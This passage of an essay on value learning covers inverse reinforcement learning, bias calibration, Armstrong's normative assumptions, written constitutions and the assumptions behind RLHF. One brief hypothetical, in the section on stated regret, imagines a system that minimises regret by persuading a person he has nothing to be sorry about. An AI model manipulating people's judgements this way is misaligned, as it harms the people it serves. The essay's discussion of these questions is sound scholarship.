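On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming one. As we would expect from the theorem, the system in the last row, which did not assume near-optimality, predicted the person's moves better than any other method but learned almost nothing about what the person wanted. A designer who chose the method with the best predictions would therefore choose the one that was worst at learning the person's goals.

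The neural network also caused errors because it only approximates planning. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planning calculation, the score for the optimal person rose to 98.1%. They concluded that the loss from approximation is much larger than the gain from learning biases, but their full results make this less clear. The exact calculation scored between 87% and 99% for every person without noise, including the biased ones, and beat both learned planners each time. But it scored only about 9% for two of the noisy people, and averaged 72% over all twelve people.

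The grids are also a fairly easy test. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming optimality often works there because anyone who eventually reaches the best square reveals where it is. That doesn't help with someone like Ben, whose weakness may keep him from ever choosing what he wants.

Ben may not be close to optimal either. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) replaces the single near-optimal person with several people of differing skill, none of them optimal, and aims to recover the rewards that ideal behaviour would maximise. This suits language model training, where feedback comes from many imperfect raters. The method doesn't need anyone to be nearly optimal, but it assumes that people differ only in skill, which is false if two raters disagree because they want different things.

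### When mistakes reveal more than good choices

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that biases often make a person's wishes easier to infer, as long as the system has the right model of the bias.

They started from the standard calculation of an optimal plan and changed one part at a time. For example, changing the probabilities gives an optimist, and ignoring everything after a certain point gives someone short-sighted. They simulated eight biases in small random environments with 64 possible reward functions. With enough data, seven of the eight biases, at some strength, made behaviour reveal more about the reward function than perfectly rational behaviour did. The exception was a distorted perception of gains and losses, based on prospect theory.

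Their driving example shows why. A simulated driver wants both to keep up speed and to move into the right-hand lane between two slower cars. The system must work out which of four weights the driver places on speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way whatever the weight. A driver who plans only three or five steps ahead also merges if speed matters little, but goes off the road to overtake if it matters a lot.

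Chan and colleagues measured success by *log loss*, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the system gives to the true answer, averaged over cases. The loss was 0.690 for drivers who planned three steps ahead, 0.824 for five and 1.383 for seven. These correspond to probabilities of about 50%, 44% and 25%. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead therefore revealed almost nothing about which of the four possible weights was correct, since a random guess has a 25% chance of being right.

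The advantage disappears if the system mistakes the bias for noise. Suppose a short-sighted person takes a small reward nearby because they can't see a larger one further off. A system that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one. In the simulations, this kind of error could make the system do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. But a system that assumed the right kind of bias with the wrong strength still often did much better than one that assumed noise.

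These results give a good reason to model biases, but they don't show which biases Ben has, because everyone in the study was simulated and the researchers already knew each person's biases.

### Calibration on tasks with known goals

Researchers can obtain labelled examples through *calibration*, in which they measure a person's biases by watching the person pursue a goal they already know. The first of Shah and colleagues' methods learns a whole planner this way.

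In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) calibrate a single number, the β in the Boltzmann formula. They give a person four known reward functions, ask for five responses to each, and choose the β that best predicts the responses. With very noisy simulated people, the calibrated β worked much better than the common default of β = 1 and nearly as well as the true β. Calibration also helped in a study with real people.

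Overestimating β did more damage than underestimating it. With β at 0.2 per minute, the odds against Ana taking a route five minutes slower are about 2.7 to 1. If the system sets β at 2, the odds are about 22,000 to 1, so after one slow trip it nearly rules out that she wants to get home quickly, even though she does.

Ghosal and colleagues also found that the Boltzmann formula with a fitted β helps when people have systematic biases. This seems to conflict with Chan and colleagues' finding that treating bias as noise can be worse than useless. The results probably differ partly because Chan and colleagues fixed β at 10 for this comparison. A fitted β falls when someone performs badly, so the system draws weaker conclusions from their behaviour.

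In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) infer a person's false beliefs about how the world responds to their actions. They assume that the person acts almost optimally given those beliefs, and that the beliefs stay the same. A single task isn't enough to identify the beliefs. If someone always tries to land a spacecraft between the same two flags, their behaviour fits the belief that every button leads straight there. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks with different goals, or assume that the beliefs are close to the truth. When twelve people played the video game Lunar Lander, the inferred beliefs explained their actions better than the game's real physics did, and the system used those beliefs to help them play.

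A system can also infer rewards without learning a planner. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a neural network to predict rewards directly from behaviour, using examples that record both. They prove that with unlimited examples and a powerful enough network, the method does as well as the behaviour allows. On the grids that Shah and colleagues used, it matched or beat the planner learned from known rewards in every case.

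They also tested it with simulated robot arms. In one test, the arm gestured towards the place where an object should go, without touching the object. The system inferred the goal well enough to close about 82% of the distance to it, compared with 90% for a system given the true rewards, while standard imitation methods made no progress. The network could also learn from arms that reached for the wrong place, as long as the error was consistent. An arm that always reaches for the mirror image of its goal is much like an anti-rational agent. Labelled examples can therefore determine the sign of the reward without any assumption that people are competent.

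The labels came from a simulator, which supplied the true rewards for 1,280 tasks in the main experiments. Schwarzer and colleagues describe learning from estimated rewards as an open problem.

### Does a bias stay the same when the goal is unknown?

The proof by Schwarzer and colleagues assumes that the behaviour the system interprets comes from the same distribution as the behaviour in its training examples. The other calibration methods similarly assume that Ben has the same biases whether or not his goal is known.

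Suppose researchers have Ben play a game in which he can take 5 points now or 10 points later, and he chooses each half the time. We measure points and meals on a common scale where β is 1. The researchers conclude that anything immediate has an extra pull on him worth 5. At lunch, he can have cake now or wait for a salad, and he takes the cake on 95% of days. By the Boltzmann formula, the cake's value plus its pull exceeds the salad's value by about 3. If the pull is 5, as in the game, he would be better off with the salad by 2. If the cake's pull is only 1, he would be better off with the cake by 2. Both accounts predict cake on 95% of days, so observing more lunches won't show which is correct.

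Researchers can test part of the premise by calibrating Ben on one game and checking whether the result holds in a second game with a different known goal. If it fails, they have good reason not to use it at lunch. If it passes, they still have to assume that it holds at lunch, because checking that directly would require knowing what Ben wants for lunch, which is what they are trying to find out.

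The premise may not hold. Shah and colleagues call their own version of it a very strong assumption, because people probably have different rules of thumb for different tasks. Ghosal and colleagues recommend a separate β for each type of feedback, since a person may find it much easier to compare two options than to demonstrate a task.

Attention can also change. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues use an agent's actions to infer what it attends to. They tested the method on artificial agents in driving scenarios taken from real traffic data. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that asks a person for new demonstrations focused on features the person seems to have neglected. The method uses one set of rationality values for the first demonstrations and another for the new ones, because the request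 changes what the person attends to. It assumes that the reward function stays the same throughout. Designers have to choose something to hold fixed in each of these methods.

Even the known goals may be less certain than they seem. Ben may want points, but he may also want to finish the game and go home. Chan and colleagues gave this uncertainty as a reason for using simulations. To collect real behaviour together with the reward functions behind it, experimenters would have to infer those reward functions, and a wrong assumption about people's biases would go unnoticed.

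### Could a language model supply the biases?

Language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, including a lot about human mistakes. A language model might therefore serve as a ready-made model of human bias in situations where nobody has done any calibration. But it would have to apply a bias in the right places, not just reproduce familiar examples.

*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) investigates where the decision biases of language models come from. Its experiments used two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas. The prompts said that the currencies were equal in value but that people tend to treat them differently, and gave examples of people's choices. In a second study, the information about choices clearly did not indicate what people preferred. The paper views the biases that language models show as mimicry without understanding. The models were GPT-4o and Qwen2.5,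 both from 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

A language model that predicted Ben's choices perfectly would give us only his policy. To separate his wishes from his weaknesses, a system would have to ask the model which of his choices were mistakes. The model's answer would depend on the judgements in its training data, so the designers would be assuming that the people who made those judgements were right about Ben.

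## Which assumptions about human judgement could fill the gap, and whose would they be?

People often agree when they judge one another's wishes and mistakes. Most people who heard about Ben's cakes and his Sunday remarks would call him weak-willed, although his behaviour doesn't favour that explanation over the others. They must be adding assumptions of their own. Armstrong set out to identify these assumptions so that designers could give them to AI systems as explicit normative assumptions.

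### What if stated regret is accurate?

Armstrong's blog post *Normative assumptions* begins with regret in the everyday sense. Suppose the designers hardcode the rule that Ben's expressions of regret are true, so that if he says he regrets the cake, he would rather have had salad. This rule excludes the rational pair, in which he loves cake and pretends otherwise, and the indifferent pair, in which he wants nothing. The weak-willed and anti-rational pairs remain, and he wants salad in both, so the helper can stock the fridge with salad instead of choosing at random, which was the best it could do before.

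The anti-rational pair is not ruled out because, under it, Ben wants salad and wants to keep quiet about it, but fails to keep quiet. Armstrong found the same problem in an example where someone receives either a sword or an iPhone at random, and says "I'm happy" after the sword and "I'm unhappy" after the iPhone. The table shows what this implies for a fully rational and a fully anti-rational person.

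| | Rational | Anti-rational |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from saying "happy" rather than "unhappy" after the sword | Positive | Negative |
| The same gain after the iPhone | Negative | Positive |
| Extra value of the sword, from behaviour alone | Any number | Any number |
| Extra value of the sword, if stated regret is accurate | Positive | Positive |

To separate the two columns, Armstrong lets the person affect their chance of getting the sword. Someone who wants the sword and tries to get it is rational about getting presents. They could still be anti-rational about speaking, but a planner that is rational in one activity and anti-rational in another is more complex than one that is rational in both. A simplicity prior cannot find the sign of the reward function by itself, but once the rule about regret has supplied the sign, the prior favours the planner that is rational in both activities.

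The rule is sometimes false. If a beloved but formal relative has just handed over the iPhone, the person may say they are delighted even if they are not. If Ben's doctor comes to Sunday lunch, Ben may only pretend to regret the cake, and if the helper believes him, it will give him the wrong food every day. The designers could add exceptions for doctors and relatives, but each exception makes the rule more complicated, so they can no longer use simplicity to decide which remarks to believe. Armstrong also warned that without other assumptions, the designers might create a system that merely minimises regret. Such a system could succeed by persuading Ben that he has nothing to be sorry about.

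He regarded normative assumptions as part of the definition of what a person wants, not as evidence about it. On this view, the rule about regret is neither correct nor incorrect. The designers have to judge for themselves whether it gives a good definition, and his own answer was "kinda".

### Answers, emotions and personal narratives

Designers could go further and trust everything people say about their values. A second post, also called *Normative assumptions*, points out that people lie and have biased opinions of themselves. A database of known lies would still depend on human judgements about which statements were lies. A man who falsely says he isn't racist may also say that he was telling the truth. If the designers ask other people about him, the answers will reflect those people's own biases.

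Honest answers can mislead too. *Learning known information when the information is not* describes an AI system that asks someone what they really want. The person says money, and confirms it when asked if they are sure. A system that accepted this answer would maximise the person's money, with bad results. A more careful system would ask about cases where the person has money without what usually goes with it, such as being rich but despised and unable to buy anything.

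*Figuring out what Alice wants, part I* suggests giving some answers a privileged status. A sober, relaxed person confiding in a computer is more likely to be truthful than a worker with an insecure job speaking on stage in front of the whole office. Most people would accept this, but they know it from their own experience of when people tell the truth, and the system doesn't have that experience.

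Emotions offer another way to find out what matters to people. Armstrong's example is anchoring, in which irrelevant numbers, such as the social security numbers used in one experiment, change what people will pay. Almost everyone calls this a bias. He imagines two variations. In the first, the seller compliments or insults the buyer, and he would bet that buyers pay more after a compliment. In the second, the seller does the same while the exchange is broadcast to the world. The buyer's offer changes in all three cases, but Armstrong would call the change a bias in the anchoring case, perfectly rational in the broadcast case, and somewhere in between when the compliment or insult is private.

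The judgement depends on which circumstances people consider relevant. Someone who prefers cereal to curry at breakfast and curry to cereal at lunch is not being inconsistent, because people accept that the time of day affects what they want to eat. They don't consider a random number in a quiet classroom relevant to what they want to pay. Armstrong suggests that people decide what is relevant using *narratives*, the stories they tell about themselves and others. These stories contain a few rich emotions, such as shame and joy, rather than many small preferences. A wish to pay prices close to random numbers doesn't fit these stories, so people dismiss it as a quirk.

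Logic cannot replace these narratives. A reader of the post gave the example of a money pump, a series of trades that takes more and more money from someone whose preferences are circular. Someone who enjoyed the cycle of trades would be paying for entertainment, although people usually treat a money pump as a clear demonstration of irrationality. To call the trades a mistake, an observer needs an account of the sorts of things people care about.

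Armstrong proposed first teaching a system to recognise the main emotions and narratives, then letting it use those categories to interpret people's answers. He acknowledged that people would supply the labels for this teaching, so they would still be answering questions. He expected the results to be more stable than if the system chose its own categories, but this was a judgement, not an experimental finding.

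### Three levels of access to an agent

Designers might try to avoid depending on what people say by examining how they think. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* lists the internal structure of the planner as one way round the impossibility theorem. Armstrong distinguishes three levels of access:

- With *black-box* access, an observer can find out what the agent does in any situation.
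- With *white-box* access, the observer can follow the agent's algorithm step by step, but the parts have meaningless names.
- With *structured white-box* access, the parts also have correct labels, such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector".

Even complete access at one level does not give complete knowledge of the next. People have a mixture of the first and third kinds of access to one another. They see behaviour, and their *theory of mind*, the everyday ability to attribute thoughts and feelings to others, supplies labels. If a speaker freezes on stage, the audience knows that the speaker is probably afraid.

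Many algorithms produce the same behaviour, since a programmer can always add steps that do nothing. Simplicity is a good guide for choosing among these algorithms because it removes such steps, but it is a poor guide for labelling an algorithm's parts. Suppose the designers require a part called "beliefs" and a part called "preferences", both connected to an action selector. A very simple way to comply is to make the first two parts only pass signals along and call everything else the action selector, which gives the indifferent pair again. Calling nearly everything "preferences" gives the greedy pair.

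Richer definitions help exclude such labellings. Armstrong suggests requiring that preferences change much more slowly than beliefs. Ben can learn in a second that the shop has run out of cake, but his taste for it may last for decades. But this requirement would not separate his tastes from his habits and prejudices, which may change just as slowly.

Perhaps no part of the algorithm corresponds to preferences. One reader suggested that preferences might be a function of many parts, which only onlookers ever calculate. Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting an agent. Another reader thought a machine might still find this interpretation natural, because a description that stores each hockey team's aim separately from its skills needs only a small correction when the teams change ends. Armstrong doubted that the simplest division would usually be the one that isolates preferences,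 but thought the question was worth testing.

### Two programs that call for opposite reasons

The poker hand from Armstrong and Mindermann's appendix shows why the labels matter. Alice holds four tens and can only call or fold. She might call to win Bob's money or to flatter him by losing. *Poker example* considers asking her, but people have strong reasons to lie about both romance and poker. Letting her raise as well would give an observer more evidence, but the observer would also have to consider more theories she might hold about Bob and more mixtures of motives.

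In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II*, Armstrong writes her reasoning as a short program. It calculates

P = a·h₁ + (1 − a)·h₂,

where h₁ estimates her chance of winning from the cards and h₂ estimates it from Bob's manner. The number a sets how much she relies on the cards. One version of the program calls if P is above 0.5, and another calls if P is below 0.5. Suppose that h₁ is 0.99, because her hand is so strong, and h₂ is 0.2, because Bob looks so confident.

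| What Alice relies on | P | Rule | Action | Apparent aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards (a = 1) | 0.99 | Call if P is above 0.5 | Call | To win |
| Bob's manner (a = 0) | 0.2 | Call if P is below 0.5 | Call | To lose |
| Cards (a = 1) | 0.99 | Call if P is below 0.5 | Fold | To lose |
| Bob's manner (a = 0) | 0.2 | Call if P is above 0.5 | Fold | To win |

An observer who sees Alice call can't tell the first program from the second. White-box access shows which rule she uses, but the last column also relies on the descriptions of h₁ and h₂. All the code shows about h₂ is that it goes down when Bob looks confident. If Alice thinks Bob bluffs, a low h₂ may mean she expects him to have a poor hand. The second program would then be calling to win, without any change to the code.

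Evidence could support one description over the other. Suppose h₂ is a learning program whose output falls after Bob reveals a good hand and rises after he reveals a bad one. Its output might also rise when Alice's own cards are better. In either case, it would be reasonable to call h₂ an estimate of her chance of winning. Armstrong argues that if an algorithm is rich enough and well enough connected to the world, only a few interpretations of its symbols make sense.

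This works better for beliefs than for preferences. The players eventually turn over the cards, so an observer can compare h₂ with what it is supposed to estimate, but the cards don't show what Alice wanted. Even if P is her estimate of her chance of winning, and she calls when it is low, she may want to win and have the rule backwards by mistake. To conclude that she wants to lose, the observer has to assume that this part of her program works as it should.

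### The 2019 research agenda

Armstrong brought these ideas together in 2019 in a research agenda, which he discussed on a podcast, Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). The aim was to build one utility function for one person at roughly one moment, in four stages:

1. Find the person's *partial preferences*. These are comparisons inside the person's own mental models, which change one thing and keep the rest the same, such as "I wish I were rich rather than poor".
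2. Work out what the ideas in them refer to, by checking which features of the world go with which features of the person's thinking.
3. Extend the partial preferences to new situations, give each a weight according to its strength, and add them up.
4. Adjust the weights using *meta-preferences*, which are wishes about one's own wishes, such as wanting to be more generous.

People have only a few partial preferences in mind at any time, so the system has to ask questions to find the others. Because questions can also give people new ideas, Armstrong allowed only short hypothetical questions that leave the person's state of mind mostly unchanged, and gave less weight to answers about extreme situations.

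Suppose Ben's taste for cake has a weight of 3, and his wish to be healthy gives salad a weight of 2. Cake is ahead by 1. Ben also wishes that he cared less about sweet things. If this meta-preference halves the weight of his taste for cake, salad is ahead by 0.5. If it removes only a quarter of the weight, cake is still ahead by 0.25. The result depends on how the designers convert the meta-preference into a number.

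The agenda avoids the impossibility theorem because it uses the person's internal models as well as their behaviour. Armstrong acknowledged that treating these models as the person's preferences is a normative assumption, which "the universe does not compel us" to make. He estimated at least a 10% chance that this approach could lead to a safe AI system.

Charlie Steiner, who also works on value learning, was sympathetic but thought the agenda had too many hand-designed parts. In image recognition, researchers had long tried to build in features that people understood, but much larger models later did better with almost none of them. He compared the agenda to a blueprint for a dam drawn by engineers who had not yet studied water and steel.

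Steiner also argued that accurate prediction would not lead a system to human values. People describe what they want in terms more abstract than biology and less abstract than population statistics, while a system that learns only to predict will tend to use finer detail. Today, "healthy" and a detailed description of healthy organs may describe the same outcomes. With better technology, someone who wanted to be healthy might be glad to become a cyborg, while someone who wanted to keep those organs would not. A reader objected that people learn the values of foreigners even though every brain stores concepts differently. Steiner replied that people who agree on all the everyday cases can reach very different conclusions about unfamiliar ones.

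Meta-preferences also worried him, because people often say things about how to weigh their values that would be disastrous if a machine acted on them. This is a serious objection to the fourth stage, where a single remark by Ben could reverse the result.

### How people interpret one another

According to Armstrong, people can judge what others want because evolution gave them similar mental equipment. Suppose each person has a similar *empathy module* that estimates what others want from what they do. Two observers who watch Ben will then reach similar conclusions. Ben uses much the same module on his own thoughts, so he will usually agree with them. People also use these estimates to predict behaviour, often successfully, which makes it seem as though they have observed Ben's wishes directly.

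Human explanations need not be simple for a machine without such a module. Armstrong compares this to explaining lightning by saying that Thor is angry, which sounds simpler than electromagnetism only to listeners whose brains already contain the complicated machinery for understanding anger.

Philosophers have proposed assumptions that serve some of the same purposes. Donald Davidson considered how to interpret a speaker of a completely unknown language. Someone who utters a sentence whenever it rains may mean that it is raining and be right, or mean that it is sunny and be wrong. What the speaker says depends on both meaning and belief, just as Ben's lunch depends on both his planner and his reward function. Davidson's solution, the *principle of charity*, was to assume that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right by the interpreter's own standards.

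David Lewis, another philosopher, extended charity to desires. He imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man and has to work out what the man believes and wants. The interpreter should attribute to him the beliefs and desires he ought to have, given the life he has led. This allows for mistakes that anyone with the same history might make.

Charity rules out the anti-rational Ben, but it doesn't settle whether the real Ben wants cake or salad. An interpreter who thinks people ought to look after their health will conclude that he wants salad, while one who thinks a daily pleasure is worth gaining a little weight will conclude that he wants cake, and both are being charitable by their own standards.

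Dennett's intentional stance uses similar steps. The observer treats something as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Armstrong accepts that this predicts people well. But a helper needs to know which desires to satisfy, and accurate predictions don't show that. The stance also predicts a chess program's moves very well by treating it as wanting to win, but nobody concludes from this that they should let it win.

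A reader of Armstrong's posts objected that the same reasoning would prove that computers have no files. A computer's circuits can be simulated exactly without referring to files, just as Ben can be simulated exactly without referring to wishes. But the rough rule that files are whatever appears in the file viewer is good enough for most purposes. For values, the reader suggested the rule that people's actions serve their values better than most possible actions would. This is a much weaker assumption than full rationality. It is close to the assumption in Kosoy's formula, so it has the same trouble with someone who consistently fails to get what he wants.

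### Would a few labelled examples be enough?

Armstrong described an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario. In the optimistic one, designers label a few examples, such as "anchoring is a bias" and "people often don't think of courses of action they have never seen", and a learning algorithm then forms general categories of preference, belief and bias that match the human ones. In the pessimistic one, preferences, beliefs and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate. Racial bias, hindsight bias and the illusion of control seem very different from anchoring and from one another, and some biases may be more like preferences than like other biases. Armstrong felt that only a few assumptions would probably be necessary, though maybe more than some optimists believed.

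One reader proposed reducing the number of assumptions by comparing what people do with what they approve of. For instance, people discount the future more in their actions than in their stated preferences. If people's wishes stay the same between acting and approving while their biases vary, the differences would reveal the biases. That condition is itself a normative assumption. It works for Ben if he approves of salad and eats cake, but it would lead to the wrong conclusion about someone who approves of opera to impress others and actually prefers pop songs.

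Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thought that the concept of wanting needn't be harder to learn than other vague concepts. He imagined a new factory worker shadowing a colleague who, several times a day, says that the Big Machine is "flooping" and hits it. The worker gradually learns that flooping usually goes with a certain noise, a loose belt and a gear out of place, although some cases remain unclear even to the colleague. Byrnes thought aliens could likewise learn from labelled examples what it is to want to take a walk or braid one's hair, and eventually what wanting is in general. With enough examples, their choice of learning algorithm would hardly matter.

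Byrnes presented this as compatible with the impossibility theorem, and he was right. The theorem rules out learning what people want from unlabelled behaviour, and his labels are normative assumptions. His proposal is attractive because nobody has to define wanting. But the unclear cases are a bigger problem for wanting than for flooping. The factory can test whether hitting the machine gets it working again, whatever the colleague calls the fault. With Ben's cake, people who disagree about the label have no such test.

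Relations between values could let a system learn more from each label. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) points out that people have values they never get a chance to show. He has never met the French president's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin would not want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, because a scorpion threatens things that almost everyone values, such as health.

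His formula for the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x),

where r(o) is the value of o for its own sake. Impact(o, x) is how much o changes the expected value of another outcome x, according to what the person believes. Suppose that catching flu is worth −100 to a woman called Miriam and staying well is worth 0. She believes that a vaccine would cut her risk from 10% to 4%. If she doesn't care about being vaccinated for its own sake, vaccination is worth −4 − (−10) = 6 to her. A system that knows how she feels about flu can infer that she wants the vaccine, even if it has never seen her near a clinic.

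If Miriam gets vaccinated to avoid flu, a standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) system may conclude that she finds vaccination itself rewarding. It might then go on vaccinating her after she is immune. De Font-Reaulx attributes this mistake to the usual form of utility functions, which record how much people value things but not why.

De Font-Reaulx's argument gives some support to the optimistic scenario, but it still requires normative assumptions. If every r in the formula changes sign, every V changes sign too. An anti-rational Miriam who wants flu, and therefore doesn't want the vaccine, still gets vaccinated, because she always picks the option she values less. Her values depend on one another equally strongly in both versions, but one label, that she would rather not have flu, is enough to decide between them. The same label also helps the system infer her preferences about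 hand-washing, crowded trains and anything else she believes affects her risk. The system still needs information about what she believes and which things she values for their own sake. He leaves open what the system should do when her beliefs are false, as with someone who smokes because they think it is nearly harmless.

### Who decides what counts as clickbait?

If the labels contain the assumptions, the labellers decide what the system learns. Armstrong's main example is a company that wants less clickbait on its feeds and uses a method that could well work. Programmers collect examples, study how users respond to them and train a neural network to find similar posts. They then sort the candidates by hand, retrain the network, audit the results and remove apparent errors.

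The same procedure would work for photographs of dogs, but dogs have a more or less objective definition. Clickbait is something that people are likely to click on but don't really want to see, so its definition depends on their preferences as well as their behaviour. Whenever the programmers choose an example, sort a post or decide that the network has trained for long enough, they are therefore judging what users want.

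Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, built a toy model that illustrates how much depends on this division. Each simulated video has five numbers for features that people enjoy, such as its storyline, and five for tricks, such as cliff-hangers. Each viewer has ten matching numbers. The probability that a viewer watches to the end is

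exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²),

where Δ_R is the distance between the viewer's preferences and what the video offers, and Δ_p is the distance between the viewer's weaknesses and the video's tricks. Every day, a recommender chooses one of 1,000 videos.

| What the recommender aims for | Videos watched to the end | Average reward to the viewer |
|---|---|---|
| A completed viewing, with full knowledge of preferences and weaknesses | About 77% | About −2.4 |
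| The best match with the viewer's preferences | About 46% | About 3 |

A reward of zero represents whatever else the viewer could have been doing, so the first recommender left people worse off than if they had done something else. The formula treats the two distances the same way, so it would fit the viewing records just as well if the labels were swapped, with cliff-hangers counted as a preference and storylines as a trick. A recommender designed to please people would then give them the best cliff-hangers it could find.

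Gorman and Armstrong think a full list of normative assumptions would be far too long to write by hand. It would have to include facts so obvious that nobody thinks of stating them, such as that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry. They expect developers to try some assumptions, see what the system does, and revise. Deciding that a result looks wrong again depends on the developers' own values.

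Armstrong considers this acceptable when the developers resemble the users and the situations are familiar. But the study of Americans and Indians, which Armstrong cites in a post about empathy modules, suggests that developers and users from different cultures may interpret the same behaviour differently. Americans tended to explain behaviour by a person's character, while Indians gave more weight to circumstances. Suppose a man reads celebrity gossip every night. An observer who looks to his character may conclude that he likes gossip and would then leave it in his feed, while one who looks to his circumstances may conclude that he is tired and the app put it in front of him, and might filter it out. The study concerned explanations in general, not judgements about clickbait, so it shows only that such disagreements are likely.

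Human judgements about preferences probably don't follow a neat rule that a machine could extend to new situations, because they evolved piecemeal. Armstrong therefore expects systems that copy these judgements to do badly in such situations until developers add further assumptions.

### Language models and written constitutions

Language models make these assumptions much easier to supply. The internet is full of sentences in which someone calls a friend silly or says the friend will regret something in the morning, which is the kind of sentence Armstrong wanted to extract from people's heads. These can serve as Byrnes's labelled examples, and there are far more of them than any team could write. A model trained on them would probably call Ben weak-willed, as most people would.

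Writing is behaviour too, so the designers still have to assume that what people write about wishes and mistakes is roughly right. This is the same assumption as trusting people's answers, but applied to everyone whose writing the model has learned from, including people who disagree with each other. For example, the model may have learned from both a dietician and a food critic who wrote about people like Ben.

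*Mimicry without understanding* suggests that language models imitate human biases without understanding them. If so, they may imitate human judgements about bias in the same way. Imitation would be most reliable in situations that people have often written about, but a helper with new powers would need guidance in situations that nobody has described.

Developers can select among the judgements in the text by training on people's comparisons of answers, or by writing down principles for the model to follow. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its principles a constitution. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to consider people's long-term wellbeing as well as their immediate requests. Anthropic accepts people's reliance on Claude if they would endorse it on reflection.

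Endorsement on reflection is a normative assumption, similar to the rule about regret. Its advantage is that a polite remark to a doctor no longer counts as proof, but the reflection is usually hypothetical. If Ben asks a model to order his cake every weekday, the model has to predict what he would think after careful consideration, using judgements it learned from other people's writing. So even though the constitution determines which question the model should consider, the answer still comes largely from the training text.

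One clear advantage of a written principle over a programmer's feeling that a filter has made an obvious mistake is that outsiders can read it and object. Someone who believes that respecting Ben means giving him what he asks for can see in the document that his wellbeing counts too. But people can accept the same words and apply them differently. Two readers might agree that Ben's considered judgement should decide, and still disagree about whether he would blame himself for the cake, blame the shop for putting it by the till, or decide that he had enjoyed it.

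## What do methods that learn from human comparisons assume?

Developers often show people two answers from a language model and ask which is better. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), they fit a reward function to thousands of these comparisons and then train the language model to give answers that earn high rewards. They usually penalise it for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. The designers hardcode the assumptions that raters choose in a particular way, can see what matters in each answer, and want the same things. The fitted rewards describe what people want only if these assumptions hold.

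### From choice rates to rewards

Most versions of RLHF use the *Bradley-Terry model*, which is the Boltzmann formula for a choice between two options, with β absorbed into the rewards. The probability that a rater prefers answer a to answer b is

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))),

where r(a) and r(b) are the rewards of the two answers. Solving for the difference gives

r(a) − r(b) = ln [P / (1 − P)].

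| Share of raters who prefer a | Difference in reward |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 73% | 1 |
| 88% | 2 |
| 95% | 3 |
| 99% | 4.6 |

Suppose raters prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 88% of the time. If we set C's reward at 0, B's is 2 and A's is 3. The model then predicts that raters will prefer A to C 95% of the time, which developers can check. If the true figure is 80%, no three rewards fit all the choices, and the fitted rewards can only approximate them. If every rater prefers A to B, the model requires an infinite difference between their rewards. Developers can prevent this with a small penalty on large rewards, but then the size of the penalty determines the difference.

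Comparisons can reveal more than demonstrations do. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that the rate at which people choose one sequence of events over another is different for each difference in total reward. Unlimited comparisons of whole sequences therefore determine the difference in total reward between any two. How the total is divided among the steps may remain unclear, but this doesn't affect which sequence is best.

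This result depends on the formula being right. Someone who preferred B but mistakenly chose A 73% of the time would produce the same data as someone who preferred A and chose it 73% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model, like Boltzmann rationality in general, rules out the first person by assumption.

### What are raters comparing?

The formula also needs a quantity to compare. For a single answer, this is the answer's reward. For a video clip of someone carrying out a task, the most common model uses the total reward earned during the clip. Another uses the *shortfall*, meaning how far the decisions in the clip fall below the best ones available.

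Suppose one clip shows Ana buying a £2 lottery ticket and winning £100, and another shows her keeping her £2. The ticket pays £1 on average. The first clip is better by £98 in total reward, but the second is better by shortfall, because buying the ticket loses £1 on average. If a rater prefers the second clip because Ana made a better decision in it, a system that assumes raters compare total reward will infer that the rater would rather have £98 less.

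Designers can try to make raters fit the model instead of looking for a model that describes raters better. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this in a series of randomised experiments, reported in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They taught people the rules and rewards of a simple delivery game, then asked them to compare pairs of short routes. The vehicle lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching its destination. Because the researchers had set these rewards, they could calculate how well each model predicted the answers.

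| What the researchers changed | People per group | Closer to total reward? | Closer to shortfall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each route's total or shortfall | 39–43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Taught it in one game, then tested people in another | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No clear change |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Slightly (p < 0.05) | Slightly, but not significantly |

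Each row compares people who received the change with a control group. A p-value below 0.01 means that chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time.

Displaying the numbers is only a proof of concept, because it requires knowing the reward function that RLHF is meant to discover. Rewording the question is the easiest change in practice. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while the others saw a question about immediate outcomes or about better decision-making. In a further experiment, the researchers added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, and used a new question to try to steer people towards a third model, which adds the prospects at the end of the clip to the reward earned during it. The question moved people significantly towards the shortfall model instead.

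Better conformity usually, but not always, helped the system learn rewards that led to nearly optimal driving. People who learned to calculate total reward followed that model much more closely than the control group, yet the rewards learned from their answers worked worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of identifying rewards with the total-reward model. When teaching the shortfall model failed to carry over to a new game, they suspected fatigue, and also noticed that the control group already followed that model fairly closely, which left less room for improvement.

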